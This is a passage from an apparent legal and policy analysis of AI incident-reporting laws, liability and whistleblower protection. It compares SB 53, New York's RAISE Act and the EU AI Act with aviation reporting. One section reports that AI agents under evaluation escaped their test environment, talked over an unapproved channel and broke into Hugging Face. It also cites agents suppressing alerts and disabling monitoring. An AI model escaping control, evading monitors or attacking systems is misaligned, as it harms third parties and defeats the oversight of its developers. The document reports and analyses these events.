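Plaintiffs were citing OpenAI's internal warnings before either case. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in 2025 after their 16-year-old son killed himself, and cited the company's moderation flags on his conversations. Seven more suits that November, some for wrongful death, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was psychologically manipulative, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025).

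#### Changing the policy afterwards

OpenAI's statement that its new policy would have caught the Tumbler Ridge conversations sounds like an admission that the old one was inadequate. In the US, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence partly protects companies in this position. It stops plaintiffs from using a later safety improvement to prove negligence, so that companies do not have to choose between fixing a problem and defending a lawsuit. This reasoning is close to that behind Appendix 3, but the protection is narrower, because courts have often declined to extend it to the internal investigation that led to the improvement.

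A lower threshold for reporting also harms innocent users, few of whom are likely to sue. A company that fears being sued over a user it did not report will report more users. The lawsuits may therefore lead to more referrals than public safety requires, as well as fewer candid memos.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No user had asked them to, so the records of this incident describe the behavior of OpenAI's own models and the failure of its own controls, not misuse. OpenAI has no customer to blame, and in this respect its position is closer to Meta's than to its own in the Tumbler Ridge cases.

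OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. It then invited in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, reports their findings that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated through an unapproved channel and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

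#### What METR could publish

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's public report, apart from a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. METR states at the start of the report that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. METR's private report to OpenAI had over 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

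These terms were better than some earlier ones. When METR evaluated GPT-5, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post before publication, as METR disclosed at the time. That requirement meant OpenAI could block the whole post. Under a right to redact, a company can only remove parts of a report, and readers learn from the opening statement if it has removed something important. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both brought in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, and kept a right to redact what the evaluators publish.

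OpenAI's control over the scope of METR's review probably mattered more than its redactions. METR did not examine how OpenAI investigated the incident or what it planned to change, and the terms excluded earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. METR's questions were mostly about the agents, and its report explains in detail what they did. A plaintiff also needs to know what OpenAI's staff knew beforehand and why they did not stop the incident.

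METR also acknowledged in a footnote that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and that this concern affected its judgment in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. It stood by its conclusions. The footnote is unusually direct evidence that fear of losing access can influence what someone writes about a safety failure, although here the investigator felt the pressure, and it feared losing cooperation rather than being sued.

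Inviting outsiders may also create legal risks. OpenAI would struggle to claim the self-critical analysis privilege for material it showed to METR, just as the airlines did for reports they shared with the FAA, and a plaintiff could ask for the fuller private report.

### California's lawsuit

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, opened an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. It accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking California's Unfair Competition Law. The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, make it surrender any profits from the alleged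 misconduct, and fine each defendant $2,500 per violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

#### How much came from OpenAI's own publications

OpenAI had itself published much of California's evidence of what the company knew. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta cited the company's early October report that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. He also cited a research report from a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he noted OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. The complaint's figure of about 700 attacking agents matches METR's.

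California also uses OpenAI's explanations against it. OpenAI said it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it, days later. California treats this as proof of "alarming gaps" in monitoring, though it might have been a defence against the charge that OpenAI knowingly let the attack continue.

OpenAI told Attorney General Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). These were OpenAI's own reports of lost control, not confirmed cyberattacks. The information OpenAI gave the office privately became public and part of the case against the company within about two months of the investigation's start. Appendix 3 would class some of it as safety data if an airline had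 volunteered it to its regulator. But Bonta is a law enforcement officer who was already investigating, so a company in that position would not expect the confidentiality that a pilot gets from NASA.

#### Disclosure as evidence and as a defence

California's nuisance claim gives a developer a reason not to publish its safety findings, while its unfair competition claim gives it a reason to publish them. For the nuisance claim, what OpenAI knew about its agents bears on whether the way it tested them was reasonable, so each published warning helps the state. The unfair competition claim alleges in part that OpenAI deceived the public by promising strict controls and constant oversight. Under that law, a plaintiff generally has to prove only that the statements were likely to mislead, not that the company intended them to. Publishing failures promptly makes it harder to accuse a company of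 hiding them. OpenAI is exposed under this claim because its assurances differ from its findings, and it could reduce that exposure by disclosing more or promising less.

OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and to its stronger safeguards. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that the company also denied obstructing the investigation and said it had briefed the attorney general's office several times. According to *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (The Vanguard USA, 2026), the state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications.

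If both descriptions are accurate, OpenAI was open about the findings it selected but guarded about the underlying records. Plaintiffs can obtain those records through a lawsuit. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery might produce a fuller account of what happened, though a settlement could end the case before the public sees much of it.

### Has legal exposure made developers say less?

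OpenAI kept publishing while it was under investigation. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that on 16 September the company adopted a framework for disclosing incidents that favours transparency "even when significance is uncertain". CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that, shortly before Bonta announced a subpoena, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. The reports on disabled monitoring and on supervision that California later quoted also appeared during the investigation. By then OpenAI was facing dozens of suits over Tumbler Ridge, and a nonprofit had sued it over Hugging Face on 29 September.

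Anthropic and Meta also acknowledged that their AI systems had hacked into places they should not have. So the strong version of the deterrence argument, that developers facing lawsuits will stop publishing adverse findings, was wrong for at least these companies in this period.

The weaker version of the claim is still plausible. Reuters noted that OpenAI and other developers often disclosed such incidents weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. Hugging Face had discovered the July attack itself, so OpenAI could not have kept it secret for long. Once outsiders know about an incident, publishing a detailed account does a company less harm and may improve its reputation. How a company handles incidents that only it knows about is a better test. OpenAI had counted the 80 or so losses of control and reported them to the state, but had not fully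 disclosed them to the public. Fear of lawsuits could explain this, but so could security concerns or an unfinished review.

It is also too early to tell whether the suit will make developers more guarded. California sued less than three weeks ago, after OpenAI had published the findings that the state used against it. Any change would show up in what developers publish in 2027.

None of this can reveal findings that nobody wrote down. An analyst who has read about Tumbler Ridge might phone a manager instead of recording a recommendation to call the police. The file would then show a flag and a ban, but no sign of disagreement. Fifteen states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its Hugging Face records. The company therefore cannot lawfully destroy them, but the demand does not make anyone write a frank analysis.

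Outsiders could at least measure part of the gap for agents. The systems automatically record what agents do, as radar does for aircraft, so an embedded evaluator with access to the logs could look for serious incidents and check how many appear in the company's own register. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has called for developers to track incidents systematically and for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Evaluators could make the same comparison for user conversations if they could read them without violating users' privacy. The comparison would not reveal the opinions of the dozen or so employees who debated whether to call the police. There is a record of those only if someone writes them down or, as at OpenAI, tells a journalist.

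## What AI incident-reporting laws protect

OpenAI told California's attorney general about more than 80 losses of control while he was investigating the company. California law also requires AI developers to report serious incidents without waiting for an investigation. But the state said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the reporting threshold, according to Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026).

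New York, Illinois and the European Union have laws similar to California's. The Californian, New York and EU laws give the government's copy of a report some protection from disclosure to journalists. None of these three laws stops a regulator, a prosecutor or an injured person from using a report against the company that filed it. Such use is the main thing Appendix 3 forbids.

### What California counts as an incident

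California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started training a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year are "large" and have extra duties.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", which means any of these:

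- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds), alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

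A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

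Only the part about deception covers anything like a near-miss, whereas aviation's reporting systems exist largely to collect near-misses. The Hugging Face agents got around OpenAI's controls, but this would count as a critical safety incident only if the agents had deceived OpenAI and their behaviour showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. That is a difficult judgment, and the developer makes it first.

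The Tumbler Ridge conversations would not have qualified as a critical safety incident either, even if the law had been in force when OpenAI reviewed them. The user wrote about gun violence that a person would commit, with far fewer than 50 victims. The law's 24-hour rule for imminent danger would not have applied, because it covers only what already qualifies as a critical safety incident.

Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe the purpose of SB 53 as generating evidence about AI risks for future policy, and say California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The threshold is an obstacle to this. OpenAI has asked for a wider law, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Developers' duties may grow, because Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies in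 September 2026 to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

### What happens to a Californian report

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that handles disasters, within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

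The report must give the date, a short description, whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model, and the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident. Those reasons could be damaging in court. A company would have to write, for example, that it lost control of its model and that someone died as a result. American courts generally allow a party's own statements as evidence against it, so the report could be strong evidence for a plaintiff.

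SB 53 exempts AI incident reports from California's right-to-know law. This exemption is narrower than the protection in Annex 19's Appendix 3, because such exemptions generally let an agency refuse a request but don't forbid it to publish. Aviation keeps reports confidential mainly so that people will keep filing them. California's legislature instead found that releasing AI reports could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. It did not mention whether disclosure would make developers less candid.

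The attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services may send reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. They do not have to consider whether sharing a report will make developers less willing to file future ones, which an authority must weigh under two of Appendix 3's three exceptions.

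SB 53 does not bar anyone from using a report in enforcement or in a lawsuit. The act states that it does not limit any rights or remedies under existing law, so an injured person can still ask the developer for its copy of the report and related internal messages. Only the attorney general can sue over a breach of the reporting duty itself.

A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A smaller frontier developer has the same duty but faces no penalty under the act for ignoring it. A company with a borderline incident therefore has to weigh a modest fine against the possible cost of giving the state evidence for a much larger case. Meta's settlement with the states, for example, ran to billions of dollars. This gives companies' lawyers a good reason to read the definition of an incident narrowly. It doesn't mean that companies will hide incidents,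 and false statements about catastrophic risk carry their own penalty.

### Which employees the Californian law protects

SB 53 protects employees better than it protects companies. A frontier developer may not punish a "covered employee" for reporting a concern to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. The protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act.

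An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If she shows that her disclosure contributed to the company's action, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway for legitimate reasons. A court deciding whether to give her temporary protection must consider the "chilling effect" on her colleagues. The legislature has already accepted that retaliation can deter others, so the employee does not have to prove it, unlike the Canadian accident investigators in the Halifax case, who in effect had to.

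Large developers must also have a channel for anonymous reports of the same dangers and violations. They must update the reporter every month and share the disclosures every quarter with officers and directors, except those accused of wrongdoing. The quarterly sharing is useful because California's rule on punitive damages gives companies a reason to keep written warnings away from executives. It will make it harder for executives at a large developer to claim that nobody told them, at least about the most serious dangers.

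The main weakness is the definition of a covered employee, which includes only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Luskin (2025) objects in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that this leaves out contractors, consultants, external auditors and employees in other roles. The OpenAI staff who debated calling the police about the Tumbler Ridge user might not have qualified, because the danger they were assessing was much smaller than a catastrophe. California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 preserves, would still have been available to them, but it mainly covers reports of legal violations.

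SB 53 does not protect people who talk to journalists, although leaks to the press started much of the litigation against Meta and gave British Columbia a central allegation against OpenAI. The act also has no equivalent of just culture. If an engineer reports that her own change disabled a safeguard, the act bars her employer from dismissing her for reporting it, but not for making the change.

Employees may not feel free to use these rights. NPR reports that California accuses OpenAI of discouraging its staff from speaking up about safety.

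### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments align the act with California's.

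The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* copies SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident almost word for word, so it has the same gap for near-misses. Its reporting deadline is much shorter, at 72 hours from when a developer decides that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. As in California, the developer may correct the report later. A first account written in three days is more likely to be wrong, and a plaintiff could point to every difference between the two versions.

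The reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) exempts them from the state's right-to-know law, and they stay exempt if the office passes them to another government body. The office must consider sending reports to the attorney general, who can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

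The exemption appears to contain a drafting error. It also covers assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use that developers submit under section 1421, but the duty to submit them is in section 1422. A court would probably read the exemption as the legislature intended, but until one does, a journalist could argue that the assessments must be disclosed.

Like SB 53, the RAISE Act leaves other legal rights and remedies intact and does not restrict the use of reports in court. It bars private lawsuits over violations of the act, but not lawsuits over harm from an incident. Under the act, a large developer may still argue that someone or something else was responsible for an injury. This is the closest either state comes to saying that a report is not an admission of fault, and it only preserves a defence the developer would presumably have had anyway.

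New York's act does not protect employees, although MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that earlier drafts did.

Illinois passed its own law in July 2026. From January 2028, developers will have to report incidents to both the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. The attorney general is also the only official who can enforce the act in civil court. Developers will therefore report directly to the office that can sue them, without a neutral intermediary like the one NASA's reporting system put between pilots and the agency that could punish them.

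National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds that the law protects employees who raise safety concerns and requires large developers to undergo yearly independent audits and publish redacted versions of them. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that California set standards for AI audits and created a register of auditors in September 2026. Audits could produce findings that no incident report would contain, but each audit also gives plaintiffs another document to request.

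### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has two separate duties to report incidents. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants. They must tell national authorities about a serious incident, meaning one that directly or indirectly leads to:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
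- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This definition is much wider than California's, since one death or one serious injury is enough. But it still requires harm.

The original starting date was 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules on high-risk systems, but not the duties of companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models.

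The European Commission's September 2025 notice, *AI Act*, announced draft guidance on Article 73 and a template for reports. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the draft clarifies what makes an incident serious and how the reporting duty interacts with other EU reporting rules. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* says the draft lists early warning, provider accountability, corrective action and public trust as purposes of the reports.

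Accountability is a reasonable aim, but it makes these reports very different from aviation's. Regulation 376/2014 forbids EU governments from using aviation reports to attribute blame or liability. An authority that uses an AI company's report to penalize the company is using the report for one of its stated purposes.

#### General-purpose models

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk. The law presumes this risk for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of systemic-risk models must track and document serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, part of the Commission. This duty has applied since August 2025.

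The Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can follow to show that they comply, adds detail. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists deadlines of:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights.

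Developers then send updates every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

Reporting schemes sometimes state that a report is not an admission of fault. In a voluntary code, this statement could not bind a national court. Even in a statute, it would protect much less than Appendix 3 does, because a claimant could still use the reported facts. For example, if a developer reported that it had known about a faulty filter for three weeks, a claimant could use that fact to argue negligence even though the developer had not admitted it.

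Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models for breaking their obligations. The AI Office, which collects their incident reports, is part of the Commission, so companies report to the institution that can fine them. Pilots were in a similar position when the FAA tried to collect their reports itself. Companies may trust the AI Office more than pilots trusted the FAA, but the law doesn't offer to waive penalties to encourage them to report.

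#### Confidentiality and whistleblowers

Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to respect the confidentiality of information they obtain under it. This protects trade secrets, source code, security interests, the effective conduct of inspections and audits, and the conduct of criminal and administrative proceedings. In aviation, by contrast, confidentiality is supposed to keep reports out of such proceedings. Article 78 also preserves any duty to provide information under a member state's criminal law.

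An injured person would normally seek evidence from the company, where Article 78 does not apply. EU countries have traditionally given claimants less access to an opponent's files than American discovery does. The revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software, narrows this difference by letting courts order a company to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law.

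Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's general whistleblower directive to reports of violations of the Act. The directive covers current employees, former staff and contractors, and in some circumstances it protects people who go to the press. In these respects it is considerably better than SB 53. But it is designed for reports of lawbreaking, so it may not help an analyst who reports that a lawful safeguard doesn't work.

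### How the laws compare with Appendix 3

| Part of Appendix 3 | California | New York | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on use in proceedings | None | None | None |
| Protection from public disclosure | Incident reports are exempt from the right-to-know law | Same, and the exemption follows a report to other agencies | Authorities must respect confidentiality |
| Protection of the company as a source | None against legal action | None, though a large developer may still blame others | Trade secrets, but not protection from liability |
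| Protection of employees | Risk staff who report catastrophic dangers or violations of the act | None in the act | People who report violations of the act |
| Exceptions | Officials may share reports after considering secrecy and security | Officials may share reports at their discretion | Duties under national criminal law still apply |
| Custodian | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office or national authorities |
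| Who seeks or imposes penalties for not reporting | Attorney general | Attorney general | Commission or national authorities |

The AI laws don't ban the use of incident reports in court, so they need no exceptions to allow it. A judge would apply the ordinary rules of evidence and would not have to consider how admitting a report might affect future reporting.

### A foiled attack that harmed nobody

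Suppose in February 2027 a customer of a large AI developer tries to use its model to break into the payroll systems of twelve companies. He divides the work into steps that look harmless. After 40 requests, the developer's monitoring detects the pattern, and staff ban him before he gets into any of the systems. An analyst writes a memo explaining why the filter missed the first 40 requests. She adds that she had warned about this weakness in October and that her manager had postponed the repair.

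This misuse finding is an AI company's closest equivalent to a good near-miss report because it describes a hazard, a control that failed and another that worked.

No part of California's definition fits. The customer did not touch the model's weights, nobody was hurt, and the developer never lost control of the model. The customer deceived the developer, but the model did not. New York has the same definition, so the attempt does not qualify there either, and Illinois will not require any incident reports until 2028. In the EU, the attempt led to none of the harms that make an incident serious. It would probably not count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code either, because the customer did not get in.

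Some of the finding could still reach the public. California requires the developer to publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks when it releases its next model. If the assessors have read the memo, they may revise their estimate of what an attacker could do. But no law requires the analyst's manager to show them the memo.

If the developer writes to California about the near-miss anyway, a journalist might be able to obtain the letter under the state's right-to-know law, unless another exemption applies. SB 53 exempts only reports "of a critical safety incident", which this was not, and New York's exemption has the same limit. A company that volunteers a near-miss in California therefore gets less protection than one that reports a death because it has to, whereas Annex 19 protects voluntary reports more strongly than mandatory ones. In the EU, the letter would probably be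 covered by Article 78, which is not limited to mandatory reports.

Now suppose the developer tells nobody, and in August another customer uses the same method to shut down a hospital's computers. A patient is injured. Several people will want the memo:

- The patient's lawyer can demand it in discovery if she sues in an American court. It shows that the developer knew about the weakness, and since when.
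- California's attorney general can subpoena it, as he did with OpenAI's records, and quote it in a public complaint.
- A journalist has no right to it, because the government never had a copy, but may get it from an employee or from the court file.

If a lawyer asked for the memo, the developer might argue that it is privileged, though Meta's experience suggests that judges could disagree. The new reporting laws would give the developer no other argument.

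Under Appendix 3, an airline's equivalent of the memo would be harder to get if it came from a voluntary report, because the patient would need an exception. She might well get one on the justice ground, since the memo could be the only evidence that the company knew. She could also point to the postponed repair as a sign of gross negligence.

The analyst has little legal protection either. If she takes her concerns to the attorney general in March, before anyone is hurt, SB 53 protects her only if her job includes managing the risk of critical safety incidents and she reasonably believes that the weakness creates a catastrophic risk or that her employer has broken the act. Damage to twelve payroll systems would be far below the act's $1 billion threshold for catastrophic damage. She could argue that attackers might use the same method on something much larger, but she could lose her job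 if a court disagreed.

### What Congress might change

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would help her more. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies from retaliation for reporting security vulnerabilities or violations, including a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger to public safety. A postponed repair might count as such a failure. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in January, a member will have to reintroduce it.

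Congress could also replace the state reporting laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so overriding one takes a court ruling or an act of Congress.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft act in June 2026. According to Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, it would require the largest developers to report critical incidents to federal regulators, with penalties of up to $1 million a day, and would for three years override state laws that specifically regulate model development. Penalties that large would make failing to report an incident far more expensive than it is in California.

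By November, Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act, another of her bills with Obernolte, so that it would expand incident reporting and override only state laws less strict than its own rules. Obernolte, a Republican, had not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats won both houses in the midterm elections, so the version that leaves stricter state laws in place probably has better prospects from January.

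A federal reporting duty might replace the state reports even if it didn't override state law. California and New York can both accept compliance with a strict enough federal rule in place of their own, though New York would still require a copy of each report. The confidentiality of the original report would then depend mostly on the federal agency that received it.

Congress may also ask developers for the findings directly. Democrats have signalled that their oversight of AI companies will cover the disclosure of safety incidents, and a state's exemption from public records requests would not stop a congressional committee from subpoenaing a developer.

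## Proposals to protect AI developers' misuse findings

Under the AI reporting laws, almost anyone who sues a developer can ask for a memo like the one about the payroll attack. Several researchers want to give such records more protection, usually modeled on aviation's. Few of them discuss misuse, and they disagree about whether to protect the employee who raises a concern, the company or the report itself. American laws on medical errors and cyberattacks are more precise about who or what is protected than any of the AI proposals.

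### What the proposals would protect

The least controversial idea is a confidential channel for individuals. The World Economic Forum's *How can the aviation industry make AI safer?* (2022) suggests a database where AI professionals could safely raise ethical concerns. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned, cites NASA's system as an example of using confidentiality to encourage reports.

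Legal scholar Michael Chatzipanagiotis goes further in a 2026 article on incident reporting under the EU's AI Act. His main recommendations, as summarized in *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), are to separate reports from liability and to create independent authorities to investigate incidents. Ansari adds that when the same bodies operate, regulate and investigate, companies tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicize them.

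Separating reports from liability could mean barring the authority that receives a report from fining the company over it, much as the FAA is barred from using NASA's reports for enforcement. It could also mean barring injured people from using the report in court, which would harm them much more. Either version would conflict with the European Commission's aim, in its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), of holding providers accountable. The Commission does tell developers of general-purpose models that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal, but that assurance is much weaker than either version.

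For *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) consulted 23 experts about reporting attacks on AI agents. They cite Regulation 376/2014, the EU's aviation reporting law, as proof that a state can require reports without punishing the reporter, and suggest a similar approach for the AI Act. But the regulation protects individuals from punishment, whereas the AI Act requires companies to report. Copying the regulation would clearly help an engineer who tells her employer about a fault. Legislators would still have to decide how far to protect the employer.

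Pustozerova and colleagues would also vary the detail in a report depending on whether it is for the public, researchers reproducing the incident or a court. They prefer fixed categories to narrative text, which can reveal trade secrets or identify people. They warn that someone might attack a company just to force its secrets into an incident report. That risk is a good reason for confidentiality, but categories alone would lose much of what makes aviation reports useful. For example, the category "wrong altitude" would leave out a pilot's explanation that she was answering a call from the cabin.

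Another approach is to offer companies leniency. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a safe harbour that could give developers a reduced penalty or immunity if they find a violation through systematic auditing, disclose it promptly and correct it, except in certain serious or bad-faith cases. The FAA's disclosure programme had similar conditions, but Southwest Airlines still received lenient treatment while flying uninspected aircraft, so a safe harbour for AI would need someone independent to check that the violation had been corrected. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025), on India, also recommends protecting good-faith reports from liability and having regulators conceal the identities of the people and organizations that submit them.

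Other proposals would create safe harbours for outside researchers. Someone who tests whether a model will help with a crime may break the developer's terms of use, lose her account or risk a claim under computer crime law. A safe harbour would protect her if she acted in good faith and reported the flaw responsibly. Legal scholars and practitioners consider such protection vital to security research, according to *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems. Safe harbours would bring more flaws to developers' attention but would not protect anything a developer writes in response. They might even increase the developer's legal exposure, since the researcher's email would prove that the company had been warned.

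*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) acknowledges that developers may also hesitate to reveal evidence of weak safety practices. For information that would be dangerous to publish, the paper suggests sending documents to trusted outsiders through the secure tools auditors use. Those tools protect documents from theft, but a court can still order the developer or the recipient to produce the documents.

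The most thorough comparison is *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), which examines nine American industries. It finds that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, because people are reluctant to volunteer information to an agency that can fine them. One solution it discusses is to run separate systems, such as a voluntary one for learning and another that lets the public prompt regulators to audit a company.

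They doubt that NASA's system would work for AI. Railway regulators copied it, with NASA again receiving the reports, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part. Having a neutral recipient was evidently not enough to persuade most companies to join. AI developers may be even less willing to take part, because they compete over the technical details that a useful report would contain. The AI industry also has almost no unions, whereas unions help run many of the airline programmes.

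### Does liability reward not looking?

The strongest reason to protect misuse findings is that when liability depends on what a developer knew, the developer can reduce its liability by not investigating. As the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits suggest, a developer that reviews a dangerous customer gives plaintiffs better evidence than one that never looks. Some companies may therefore investigate less or record less of what they find. The people who assess the risk then lose information, even if nobody sues.

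Cybersecurity provides good evidence of this. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed more than 60 people, including lawyers, insurers, regulators and specialists who investigate break-ins. They found that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements, restricted their contact with the client's staff, and increasingly told them not to write a final report. Lawyers also routinely refused to give insurers, regulators or the police any written account of the break-in.

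CrowdStrike, a security company, said that outside lawyers directed 49% of its investigations in 2020. Some articles for lawyers recommended not producing a written report.

Interviews cannot show how often each practice occurred, or whether companies without a report suffered more break-ins later. A federal court dismissed such concerns in 2020 in a case about Capital One's data breach. Schwarcz and colleagues also mention that lawyers have a business interest in stressing confidentiality, since it keeps them in charge of the response. Some of the secrecy might therefore continue even if the law changed.

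The companies in these interviews did investigate, presumably because they had to get the attackers out of their systems. But they mostly avoided writing down or sharing what they learned, as Meta's lawyers apparently wanted researchers to do. The evidence therefore supports the claim that liability makes companies write less better than the claim that it makes them investigate less. An AI developer can more easily avoid investigating, because a customer's fraud may cause the developer no trouble.

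*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on AI insurance, predicts that AI companies will conceal findings as victims of cyberattacks have done. This is plausible, but it is an inference from cybersecurity, not new evidence. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery. The physicians were predicting their own behaviour and had an interest in being harder to sue.

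Liability also gives companies reasons to look for misuse. A developer that finds a fraud early can stop it before more people lose money and have grounds to sue. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by about 10%. Companies may have taken more care because they expected enforcement. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that stopped letting companies stay silent about stolen encrypted data when the thieves also took the key.

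Kesari's results are better evidence than the interviews of what happened to the public, because complaints come closer to measuring harm. Both findings can be true, since the threat of enforcement may make companies safer overall while making their internal accounts less useful.

To keep both benefits, Schwarcz and colleagues propose making the records of an incident response confidential, whether or not a lawyer was involved, and requiring companies to disclose specific forensic evidence and analysis. A company would then gain little by telling investigators to put nothing in writing, because it would have to disclose the important facts anyway.

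### Hospitals: privileged analysis and open records

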